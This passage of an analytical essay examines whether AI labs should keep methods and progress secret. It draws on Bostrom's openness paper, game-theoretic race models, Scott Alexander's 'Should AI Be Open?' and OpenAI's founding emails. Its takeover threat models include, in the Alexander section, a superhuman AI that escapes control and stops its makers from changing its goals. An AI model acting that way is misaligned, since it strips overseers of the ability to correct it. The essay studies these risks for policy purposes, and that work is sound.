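and its probability of having them all is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the lone researcher to build AGI in that time.

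If each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of 0.01 a year, then over five years a lone researcher has about a 4.9% chance of finding it, and a group of 20 has about a 63% chance. If AGI takes one key idea, the group is about 13 times as likely to succeed, and each additional idea multiplies that advantage by about 13. If it takes three, the group has a 25% chance of finding them all and the lone researcher has about 1 chance in 8,600, a ratio of about 2,200.

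Bostrom used the formula to show that closed development favours large organisations. In an open field, where the winner adds one last idea to a shared stock, a group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size, so the 20 researchers would be about 20 times as likely to win as the lone researcher.

The same formula helps explain why late publication is risky. Suppose somebody publishes two of the three missing ideas. The group's chance of finishing within five years rises from 25% to 63%, a factor of about 2.5. The loner's chance rises from 1 in 8,600 to about 1 in 20, a factor of roughly 420. The people who gain the most proportionally had almost no chance without the published ideas, and the front-runner knows nothing about how careful they are.

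However, this doesn't favor a small team with secret ideas. The Singularity Institute had only a few researchers and would have been much closer to the loner than to the group. Closing early would have cut it off from other people's ideas while it was still missing several. This makes more sense of Nesov's preference for open work at the beginning, since a small group gains most from sharing when many ideas are missing.

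The model leaves out computing power. Bostrom thought it mattered a great deal whether hardware or software would be the last obstacle. If many people already have enough computing power and lack only a final algorithm, publishing the algorithm's ingredients could let a tiny group take control of the future. If computing power is scarce, openness about algorithms shifts influence towards whoever can buy the most of it, usually rich companies and governments.

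In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) answered critics who feared that open source would teach malicious or careless people to build dangerous AI. He repeated his earlier argument that building it would take giant computers, so the instructions alone wouldn't be enough for people who couldn't get the computing. This is less reassuring about a large, careless company, which can afford both the instructions and the computing.

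### Bostrom's verdicts

Even for the final stage, Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately and didn't recommend secrecy about everything. He thought labs should be more open about some things than others wherever they could reveal one without giving away another.

| Kind of openness | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good early, probably harmful late | Spreads benefits now, but tightens the race near the end |
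| Data | Much the same as science and code | Some data sets raise privacy problems, and many help with only one application |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Other labs can use them and outsiders can improve them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Helps society to prepare, but may make rivals race harder |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Helps projects with widely shared aims and builds trust |

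Bostrom didn't assess weights separately, so the table has no row for them. His reasoning about code should apply more strongly to weights, since a competitor who has them also avoids the cost of training.

He approves of sharing safety techniques, but *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that this may not always reduce the risk to humanity, because selfish people will accept larger gambles than would be good for everyone. Suppose a reckless lab will launch an AI only if the chance of disaster is below 25%, and its current design carries a 40% chance, so it waits. If a rival then publishes a technique that halves the danger, the reckless lab launches with a 20% chance of disaster. These numbers are invented, and a technique that removed nearly all the danger would still be well worth publishing, but a partial fix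 could do harm by making a bad gamble acceptable to a reckless lab.

Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities might lead to more spending on safety when it was most needed. A government that wanted to take over a leading project would also know exactly when and where to step in. But he also cited a race model he had developed with Armstrong and Shulman, in which knowing more about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous.

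Bostrom also considered telling only selected audiences, without taking a side. People who trust experts might prefer this, and might cite the European debate over genetically modified crops as a case where wide public involvement hindered a useful technology. Others would reply that programmers, executives and officials have their own interests and shouldn't settle such a large question among themselves.

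### Whether the leader would use the time

Secrecy can give a leader time for safety work but doesn't ensure that the leader will do it. There is little historical evidence about whether leaders would. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and physicists confirmed the result with a more formal analysis only after the tests. Because the first calculations were reassuring, the project's leaders never had to choose between the bomb and the survival of humanity. As Shulman (2011) observed, the case therefore provides relatively little evidence about whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe.

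It also matters how long the pause needs to be. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to this question by considering only the interests of people already alive. He started with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If it would raise people's average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, then launching it increases life expectancy when

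(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once. The condition holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The calculation changes if waiting makes the launch safer. People continue to die of ordinary causes during the delay, and those deaths have to be weighed against the falling risk of disaster. If the risk is low at the start, it is best to launch immediately, or after a couple of months if safety research is moving exceptionally fast. At higher risks the best delay is longer, though typically less than ten years. The longest waits come when safety research is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough when research is fast and waiting achieves little when it is barely moving. For many of the settings he tried, Bostrom recommended reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly run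 pause could do more harm than good.

A secret lead is supposed to make this late pause possible. But a lead measured in months covers only the shortest delays in Bostrom's model. If the right delay is four years, no plausible amount of secrecy will let one company wait that long alone. It will need an agreement with its rivals or a government that can restrain them.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom was not much reassured by the recommended pause. He read Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, which he called abhorrent in the present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and would like to reach 65, so he belongs to the group whose interests the model is meant to serve. Someone who thinks the risk is very high and safety research is slow could accept much of Bostrom's method and still want a long delay.

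### A promise the lab can take back

Bostrom found a problem in his own timing argument. A main attraction of openness is that it might keep a single company from monopolising the benefits of advanced AI. But if a lab reserves the right to close at the critical moment, he wrote, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

If a lab's competitors trust the commitment and expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose, they have less reason to cut corners to win and more reason to cooperate. They have to believe it at the end of the race, when cutting corners is most tempting. But a lab that follows the timing rule has told them it will publish while its ideas are worth relatively little and stop when they are worth the most, so a sensible competitor will use its early papers and keep racing.

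OpenAI's Charter warned that the lab would publish less in future, so nobody could fairly call a later reduction a breach. But the warning also gave competitors no reason to expect that the lab would share its important results.

A lab could instead prove that it will stay open by making openness hard to reverse, either by signing binding commitments or building a culture in which staff would revolt if it closed. Bostrom called this lock-in and thought it might create goodwill. But the lab would lose its freedom to close, and would have to publish even during the final months, when publication does the most damage to its lead.

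A lab might do better to promise a share of the benefits without promising its methods. Bostrom suggested that developers could own stock in one another, run joint research ventures, pledge to collaborate, and endorse the principle that advanced AI should serve the common good. Armstrong had proposed cross-ownership in the 2012 discussion, along with investment funds that required disclosures about AI. A competitor that owns part of the front-runner benefits if the front-runner wins, even if it never sees the code. Shares are more convincing than a pledge because the competitor owns them and doesn't have to rely on the lab's continued goodwill. Even so, shares may not reassure somebody who fears the winner will be powerful enough to ignore its shareholders.

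### Power and scrutiny near the end

As AI becomes more capable, the fear of monopoly grows along with the fear of a careless rival. A company that keeps a mediocre translation program to itself gains some customers. If it alone had an AI that could outthink every government, it could gain control over much more. Under the timing argument, labs would therefore become secretive when the public has the strongest reason to object. Hibbard said in 2016 that he wanted overwhelming public opinion in favour of transparency and against secret, large-scale AI projects.

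Bostrom accepted that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. He still thought the political effects of a closer race were probably bad on balance for humanity's long-term survival, because some future technology may make attack much easier than defence. If engineering a destructive microorganism became cheap while protecting against it remained very expensive, each additional independent group able to make one would increase the chance that somebody released it. Fewer holders of advanced AI might find it easier to coordinate against such dangers. This assumes that they would use their position to coordinate, and would be tolerable rulers if they did.

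Bostrom doubted that many AIs of similar ability would keep each other in check, as supporters of openness sometimes hope. If labs copy one another's published designs, their AIs may all contain the same flaw. Even if the AIs did balance one another, that might not protect people. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. He granted that the balance would hold under some assumptions, for instance that a strong state regulates the AIs and that they compete for human customers as companies do.

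His conclusion also depends on whose interests count. He found it more plausible that a close race would be good for people alive today, because it would make them more likely to get some share of the benefits. If those benefits are enormous, getting a small share instead of none matters far more to a person than getting a large share instead of a small one. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will care more about avoiding extinction and may accept a greater risk of monopoly.

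Outside scrutiny is also most valuable near the end. Bostrom observed that developers can more easily deceive themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. A program's inability to translate Finnish is obvious on the first attempt, but a dangerous flaw may stay hidden for years. Outsiders have less invested in the project, so they may notice problems the staff have talked themselves out of seeing. If part of the safety work depends on the finished system, as in Bostrom's case for a pause, outsiders can't do that part in advance. They need access during the same months when, according to the timing argument, the lab should shut them out.

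In the 2017 journal version of the paper, Bostrom recommended a compromise, "partial openness", that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A lab could let outside researchers examine a system without publishing how to build it. This would recover some of the scrutiny while reducing the lab's lead less than full publication would, although each person with access could leak information. It also matters who picks the outsiders, because a lab that can dismiss its critics may be left with people who agree with it.

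### Who decides that AGI is near

A lab that follows the timing rule has to guess how far away AGI is, because the lead calculated in the example can be known only in retrospect. OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 suggests that labs can become cautious too soon. If a lab waits too long, it can't correct the mistake. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, a project that starts open gives up a valuable option. That alone would favour closing early or never opening. But the Singularity Institute's experience shows that an organization that closes early loses colleagues, donors and criticism, and those losses can also be hard to reverse.

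The lab also has a financial stake in whether it publishes. As AI becomes more powerful, its methods become more commercially valuable, so a company that cares only about profit would stop publishing at about the same time as one that cares only about safety. Outsiders can't tell the two apart by what they withhold. They might learn more from how the lab uses its lead. A lab that stopped publishing for safety's sake should be willing to delay a launch, pay for safety work and allow outside checks.

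Labs may not know their own motives either. Bostrom allowed that an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group might do better without outsiders who are less conscientious, but added that most groups will probably see themselves as exceptional in this way whether or not they are. In the 2012 discussion, a reader asked Muehlhauser whether he could trust a few people with the power to shape the whole universe. Muehlhauser replied "Hell no" and called it an open problem.

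One partial remedy is to have someone outside the labs judge when AGI is close. Bostrom suggested that a trusted, neutral third party could monitor progress at different organisations, help them coordinate at key points and perhaps arbitrate their disputes. Such a body would be better placed than any single lab to make that judgement, and it wouldn't profit from the answer. It would need to know how far each lab had got, so the labs would have to show it the capabilities they were hiding from one another.

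## What race models say about hiding methods and hiding progress

Labs that report their progress to a neutral monitor don't have to reveal it to one another. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), presented the race model that Bostrom cited in his openness paper. Later models have qualified its finding that rivals are usually safer when they know less, and some recent ones reverse it.

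### A race to build the first AI

In the 2013 model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *µ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

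A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger *µ* is, the more ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 10, that is rarely enough for a weaker team to win. If *µ* is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats every fully careful team, however able.

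Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team gains by changing its own safety level. They started with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

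*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

Above this level a team does better by cutting safety further, and below it by adding some back. The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − *µ*/(*en*)

as long as *µ* is less than *en*. If *µ* is larger, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. An able team can afford more precautions, and in equilibrium it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The most capable team wins. Averaging over how capable the winner might be gives a risk of

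1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

when *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)*µ*<sup>*n*</sup>) when it is above.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. That isn't worth doing if it would get at least as much from letting the leader win, which is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety to *Δ*/*e* without provoking a challenge. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.4 pays for a safety level of 40%, and two teams that are exactly level both drop all their precautions. The leader is spending its lead on safety, much as in Bostrom's option to pause. The overall risk is

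1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1))

when *µ* is below *e*. Above that, (*µ* − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*<sup>*n*</sup>) has to be added.

With two teams and maximum enmity, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Largest possible capability, *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
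| 4 | 0 | 1/12 (8%) | 11/48 (23%) |

### Hiding progress from rivals

If both teams in the table practise capability secrecy, the risk at *µ* = 2 falls from 42% to 33%. At *µ* = 4 it falls by almost two-thirds, but at *µ* = 1 secrecy makes no difference.

Secrecy helps more at high *µ* because teams take risks for different reasons when capabilities are secret than when they are public. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, so a reckless team can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever another team is close behind, even if both are very able. As *µ* grows, races in which every team is weak become rare much faster than near-ties do.

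Risk is lowest in the column where no lab knows any lab's progress, including its own. Secrecy can't produce this condition, because a lab can't hide its progress from itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. If that ignorance protected against risk, the protection should wear off as AGI approaches and labs learn what works. At *µ* = 2, the risk would then rise from zero to 33% even if every lab kept its progress secret.

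Secrecy can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the risk is 7/9 (78%) when capabilities are private and 2/3 (67%) when they are public. At these settings, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only a third if it can't see its rival's capability. If it can, a lead of 0.25 is enough for it to choose a safety level of a half, since a rival with little enmity gives up sooner. So in the model, being truthful with rivals about capabilities is safer when labs could tolerate each other's success and recklessness counts for more than skill. According to a footnote in the paper, secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that agreements between teams require.

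### Hiding methods from rivals

The 2013 paper doesn't model the publication of methods, but the role of *µ* suggests how publication might affect the race. Adding the same amount to every team's capability would change nothing, because only the differences between teams decide the winner. If shared algorithms bring more labs close to the frontier, as Bostrom argued, those differences should shrink, which resembles lowering *µ*.

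On this reading, publishing methods raises the risk substantially. Suppose publication halves the spread *µ* from 2 to 1, again with two teams and maximum enmity. The risk then rises from 33% to 67% if progress is private, and from 42% to 67% if it is public. Hiding progress at *µ* = 2 lowered the risk by only about 8 percentage points, so in this example hiding methods reduces the risk three or four times as much as hiding progress.

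Publication may also bring in more competitors. With five teams instead of two, at *µ* = 2 and maximum enmity, the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams hide their progress. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They similarly find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 analysis of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, suggests another way that sharing could do harm. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and published methods might let it catch up.

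There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology largely determined the spread, *µ*, so publication may not change it much. They also listed "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, *e*, and lower enmity makes every version of their race safer. When progress is public, the risk depends only on the ratio of *µ* to *e*, so publication that halves the spread does no harm if it also halves the enmity, though a few conference papers probably won't reduce enmity that much. When progress is private, halving both still raises the risk from 33% to 56%.

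*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models method sharing directly and supports it. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, they all work from the same frontier and each has an equal chance of the prize no matter how much research it does, so racing no longer gains a lab anything. In an example with three labs, the labs' research share would be 0.33% if the contest for the prize were removed but findings stayed private. Full sharing could lower it to 0.06%, the share they would choose if they coordinated.

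The two results conflict because in the 2013 model a lab that has lost its technical advantage can still get ahead by skipping precautions, but in the 2026 model it can't, because all the labs arrive together with the same safety knowledge. The 2026 result depends on every lab publishing everything immediately, since a lab that kept one good finding to itself would regain an advantage. The shared frontier covers only domestic labs, so foreign competitors would need separate treatment. The 2026 model is a good argument for pooling research under an enforceable agreement, but a much weaker one for a single lab publishing while its rivals don't.

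### When a small lead decides the race

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, dropped this assumption. They kept the same trade-off between safety and speed for two states but allowed for luck. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability

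1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

Luck makes cutting corners less attractive. If two states know they are level and enmity is at its maximum, the equations give each a safety level of 2/*m*, or complete safety when *m* is 2 or less. Safety is therefore 4% at *m* = 50 and 50% at *m* = 4. In the 2013 model, safety falls to zero under the same conditions.

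When labs publish their capabilities, rivals who learn that they are close cut safety to get ahead, while rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure is more dangerous than privacy only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with *µ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, disclosure becomes more dangerous than privacy when *m* rises above about 6.

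This limits the information hazard but doesn't confine it to races decided by the slightest lead. At *m* = 6, a state that is half a point ahead wins 95% of the time. Even where the hazard exists, it can be small. With the same *µ* and *e*, the 2013 formulas, which describe the extreme case where the higher score always wins, give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public.

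Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", while the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. If the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few it had, the Americans might have hurried less. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, spurred the Americans on by showing them that a close rival had got ahead. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had been content to let run late.

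These cases show that the two effects are plausible, but not how large either would be in AI. In the missile build-up, both sides were mostly producing more of a weapon they could already make, whereas the model describes a race to invent something. The false boast is perhaps the closest parallel to AI, because a lab that hints at an extraordinary internal model and lets nobody check may frighten its rivals more than the facts would.

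Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that openness about capabilities helps early in a race, when it's uncertain whether effort will bring success, and that privacy is safer in the final stages. They cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the United States pressed ahead faster and with less attention to safety.

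This extends Bostrom's timing rule from science and code to progress, and it is just as hard to apply. The paper warns that hype can lead labs to believe, wrongly, that a little more speed will decide the race, and so to give up safety for an advantage that doesn't exist.

### When labs can hold back together

The teams in these models choose their precautions once. A team may learn that a rival is close, but it can't offer to slow down if the rival does the same, so it can only use the information to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledged that information might have different effects in a longer race where agreements are possible. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) have since modelled such a race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, after Amodei and other AI executives spoke in favour of slowing capabilities research until safety could catch up.

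Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. If the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, there is no danger. If it goes further, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or both can keep to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

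Capability secrecy is represented by a delay, *L*, between when a firm builds a model internally and when it deploys it, which is when its rival first sees it. A firm that secretly speeds up will be ahead by (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If *g* is one half and firms deploy six months after building, the firm can get three months of full-speed work ahead. Its rival can then start racing too, but it won't catch up.

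How much the delay matters depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, the firms race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, they can sustain pacing at any delay. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore argue that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. They also proved that racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so even when disclosure makes mutual restraint possible, each firm still has to believe that the other will choose it too.

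That belief matters a great deal in a companion paper. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and that its rival learns it has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to learn in time that it has stopped. Faster news usually helps. But if each firm suspects that the other would never stop, faster news also means that each loses less by racing on while it waits for proof, so each waits for the other to stop first.

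In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the firms can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, waiting for proof becomes too tempting and they race forever. Below 7 months, stopping becomes possible again. The example is extreme, since each year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. If the firms fully trusted each other's rationality, endless racing could be an equilibrium only if news took more than 15 years on average. Small improvements in transparency between distrustful labs could therefore make things worse, and building trust might achieve more.

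A rival may also care more about what the leader intends than about how far ahead it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and fears that another state will attack first to prevent it. The leader tries to show that it wouldn't use its power against the other state's sovereignty. To do this, it has to give something up, such as some of its freedom to act, because a state with worse intentions could make the same promises. This fits Bostrom's view that openness about goals is generally good, though merely stating them may not convince anyone.

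### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured *µ*, *e* or *m* for the AI race, so the percentages show whether a change raises or lowers the risk under given assumptions, but they aren't forecasts. Some of the models' omissions also make secrecy look better than it is. In the 2013 model and in that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a team that picks a safety level of 80% knows it is running a 20% risk. Real labs have to estimate the danger, and secrecy deprives them of outside scrutiny. Teams in these models also gain no customers from a reputation for safety.

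Other omissions make the race itself look safer than it is. The 2013 model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but several AI labs are likely to test dangerous systems during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter as well, both sides took fewer, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit. A safety level of 80% falls to 40% if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its own capability.

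The models also treat what each side knows as given, whereas real labs choose what to reveal and can exaggerate, leave things out or steal each other's secrets. Most of the models include only the racers, leaving out a public that could be warned and a government that could make them slow down. In the 2013 model, "private" capabilities are those that rivals can't see. A lab could meet this condition and still tell a regulator or an outside evaluator everything, and some laws now require labs to disclose part of what they know. The mathematical case for hiding progress therefore supports hiding it only from competitors.

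## The quarrel over openness at OpenAI's founding

When OpenAI's founders launched the lab on 11 December 2015, they feared that a single company, most likely Google, would build AGI and keep control of it, and they offered openness as the defence. They worried more about such a monopoly than about a close race between too many labs, which is the danger in most of the race models.

### Why Musk and Altman wanted many AIs

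In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. When that happened, OpenAI wanted there to be a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

Musk and Altman explained their thinking in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quoted in his Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said that there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and that many was probably better. Altman wanted AI to be freely available and to make individuals more capable, rather than becoming one entity "a million times more powerful than any human". When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass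 human intelligence, Altman said he expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone".

Levy then asked whether this would help Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and can act together to restrain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. With only one extremely powerful AI, he said, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

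One strength of the argument is that nobody has to trust Google or OpenAI if no organisation is powerful enough to dominate the rest. It also covers honest mistakes, since working AIs could counter a faulty one. But it depends on the AIs staying roughly equal in power and under their owners' control. It also requires defence to be about as easy as attack, which Bostrom soon questioned in his paper on openness. The argument applies most strongly to the most advanced systems, because people don't need their own AI to protect them from something like a chess program. OpenAI would therefore have to keep sharing when its AI became powerful.

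### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander, whose blog was popular in the rationalist community, published his reply on 17 December. It opens with an alternative history in which well-meaning elites in 1920 worry that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. Their physicists discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it would destroy half the planet. The elites send instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

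Alexander thought Levy and the founders had picked the wrong villain. Asking how Dr. Evil would use a superintelligent AI means assuming he could control it, and Alexander thought people had no right to expect that anyone could. He proposed a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first.

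Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight", because he skips years of testing. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will understand the danger and join his team, which would give him a head start he could use to work on safety. If he publishes what they find, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, runs them on his own supercomputer and wins. Everyone then has to move as fast as the most careless person in the world. This is essentially the Singularity Institute's old argument for withholding research, made easy for people outside the field to follow.

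Alexander gave several reasons to expect a hard takeoff. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but humans went from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands. He also suspected that human intelligence is held back by mundane limits that computers don't have, such as the size of head that fits through a birth canal. He thought that once researchers had found enough basic principles to match a cow, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many again. His example was an AI that was as intelligent as a cow on 1 January and had begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

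Much as he guessed, researchers have since gained a lot by making models bigger. But each increase in size has taken more chips, money and time, so scaling has produced years of fast progress rather than a leap within a month.

He also argued that a powerful AI would be hard to control. Google's engineers had spent years on Google Maps, and tens of millions of people used it every day, yet it still occasionally directed drivers over a cliff. Google can fix Maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might stop them from changing its goals, even if it understood that they hadn't intended those goals. And if the AI went quickly from the intelligence of a cow to superhuman intelligence, testing the weak version would teach its makers little about the strong one.

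Hard takeoff matters more to Alexander's conclusion than the difficulty of control, because he opposed openness in a hard takeoff whether or not AIs were easy to control. If progress is fast and control is easy, Dr. Evil becomes a threat after all, and Alexander thought nobody should hand him the research. If progress is fast and control is hard, Dr. Amoral destroys everyone by accident. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, because the main worry is then who controls them.

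He said much less about the case where progress is slow and the control problem is difficult, which is arguably closest to what has happened since. He assumed that slow progress would give people time to adjust their AIs until the AIs cooperated. In that case, open releases let careless people do damage but also let outsiders find faults while the systems are still weak, and he doesn't weigh these effects against each other in the essay.

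Alexander also thought the founders were exaggerating the danger of monopoly. People had once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. He argued that governments could break up or regulate an AI company that grew too strong. He preferred constitutional government to a world run by Google, but he thought losing it would be far less bad than human extinction. This is the weakest part of the essay, because Alexander relies on governments to notice in time and barely considers that a government might be the one misusing the AI.

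He ended by doubting himself, because Musk, Altman and Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's donors, were deeply concerned about AI's risks and presumably knew things he didn't. He thought they might be desperate to keep up with careless rivals and want the help of academics and open-source programmers. He hoped they at least had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

### The emails of 2 January 2016

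Sixteen days later, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a competitor, emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay. He congratulated Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then turned to the interviews in which OpenAI's founders had been praising open source. Hassabis wrote that openness was no "panacea" for safety and that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", according to the court exhibit reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). He asked for Musk's counterarguments.

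Hassabis also had a business reason to object. His lab and OpenAI were competing for the same researchers, and on launch day Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. The freedom to publish was part of what OpenAI could offer researchers. His objection could still have been sincere, since DeepMind's founders had been close to the safety debate for years.

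Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever accurately summarised the essay as arguing that, if the takeoff is hard and safety makes AI more difficult to build, a lab that open-sources everything helps any unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build a dangerous version. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was definitely right for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes".

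Musk replied "Yup" about five minutes later. Less than an hour had passed since Hassabis wrote to him.

Sutskever didn't say whether he expected a hard takeoff. His summary starts with an "if", but his conclusion is unconditional, so OpenAI would become less open as AI got closer, however fast the takeoff was. That is prudent for a lab that can't tell in advance how fast it will be, but it drops Alexander's concession that openness makes sense when progress is slow. OpenAI's staff were still unsure two years later, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, a day-by-day report on the 2026 trial. Josh Achiam, the company's chief futurist, testified that in early 2018 they didn't know whether an AI could improve itself overnight until it could take over the world, or whether that was science fiction.

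Recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing. He didn't mention outside scrutiny or the defence against monopoly. His email was short and may have left out other reasons, but on 8 December, while editing the launch announcement, Musk had likewise told Altman that the whole point of releasing it was to attract top talent.

### What the founders told the public

Sutskever's email is hard to reconcile with Altman's answer to Levy three weeks earlier, which applied even to AI that surpassed human intelligence. OpenAI had promised less in its written announcement, where it encouraged researchers to publish but didn't commit to publishing everything. It gave no hint there that the encouragement might end, though the founders had been privately discussing limits for months.

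| When | Who was speaking, and to whom | Position on withholding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman to Musk, privately | The founders should keep discussing what to open-source and what not to |
| November 2015 | Altman to Musk, privately | The bylaws should require the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity |
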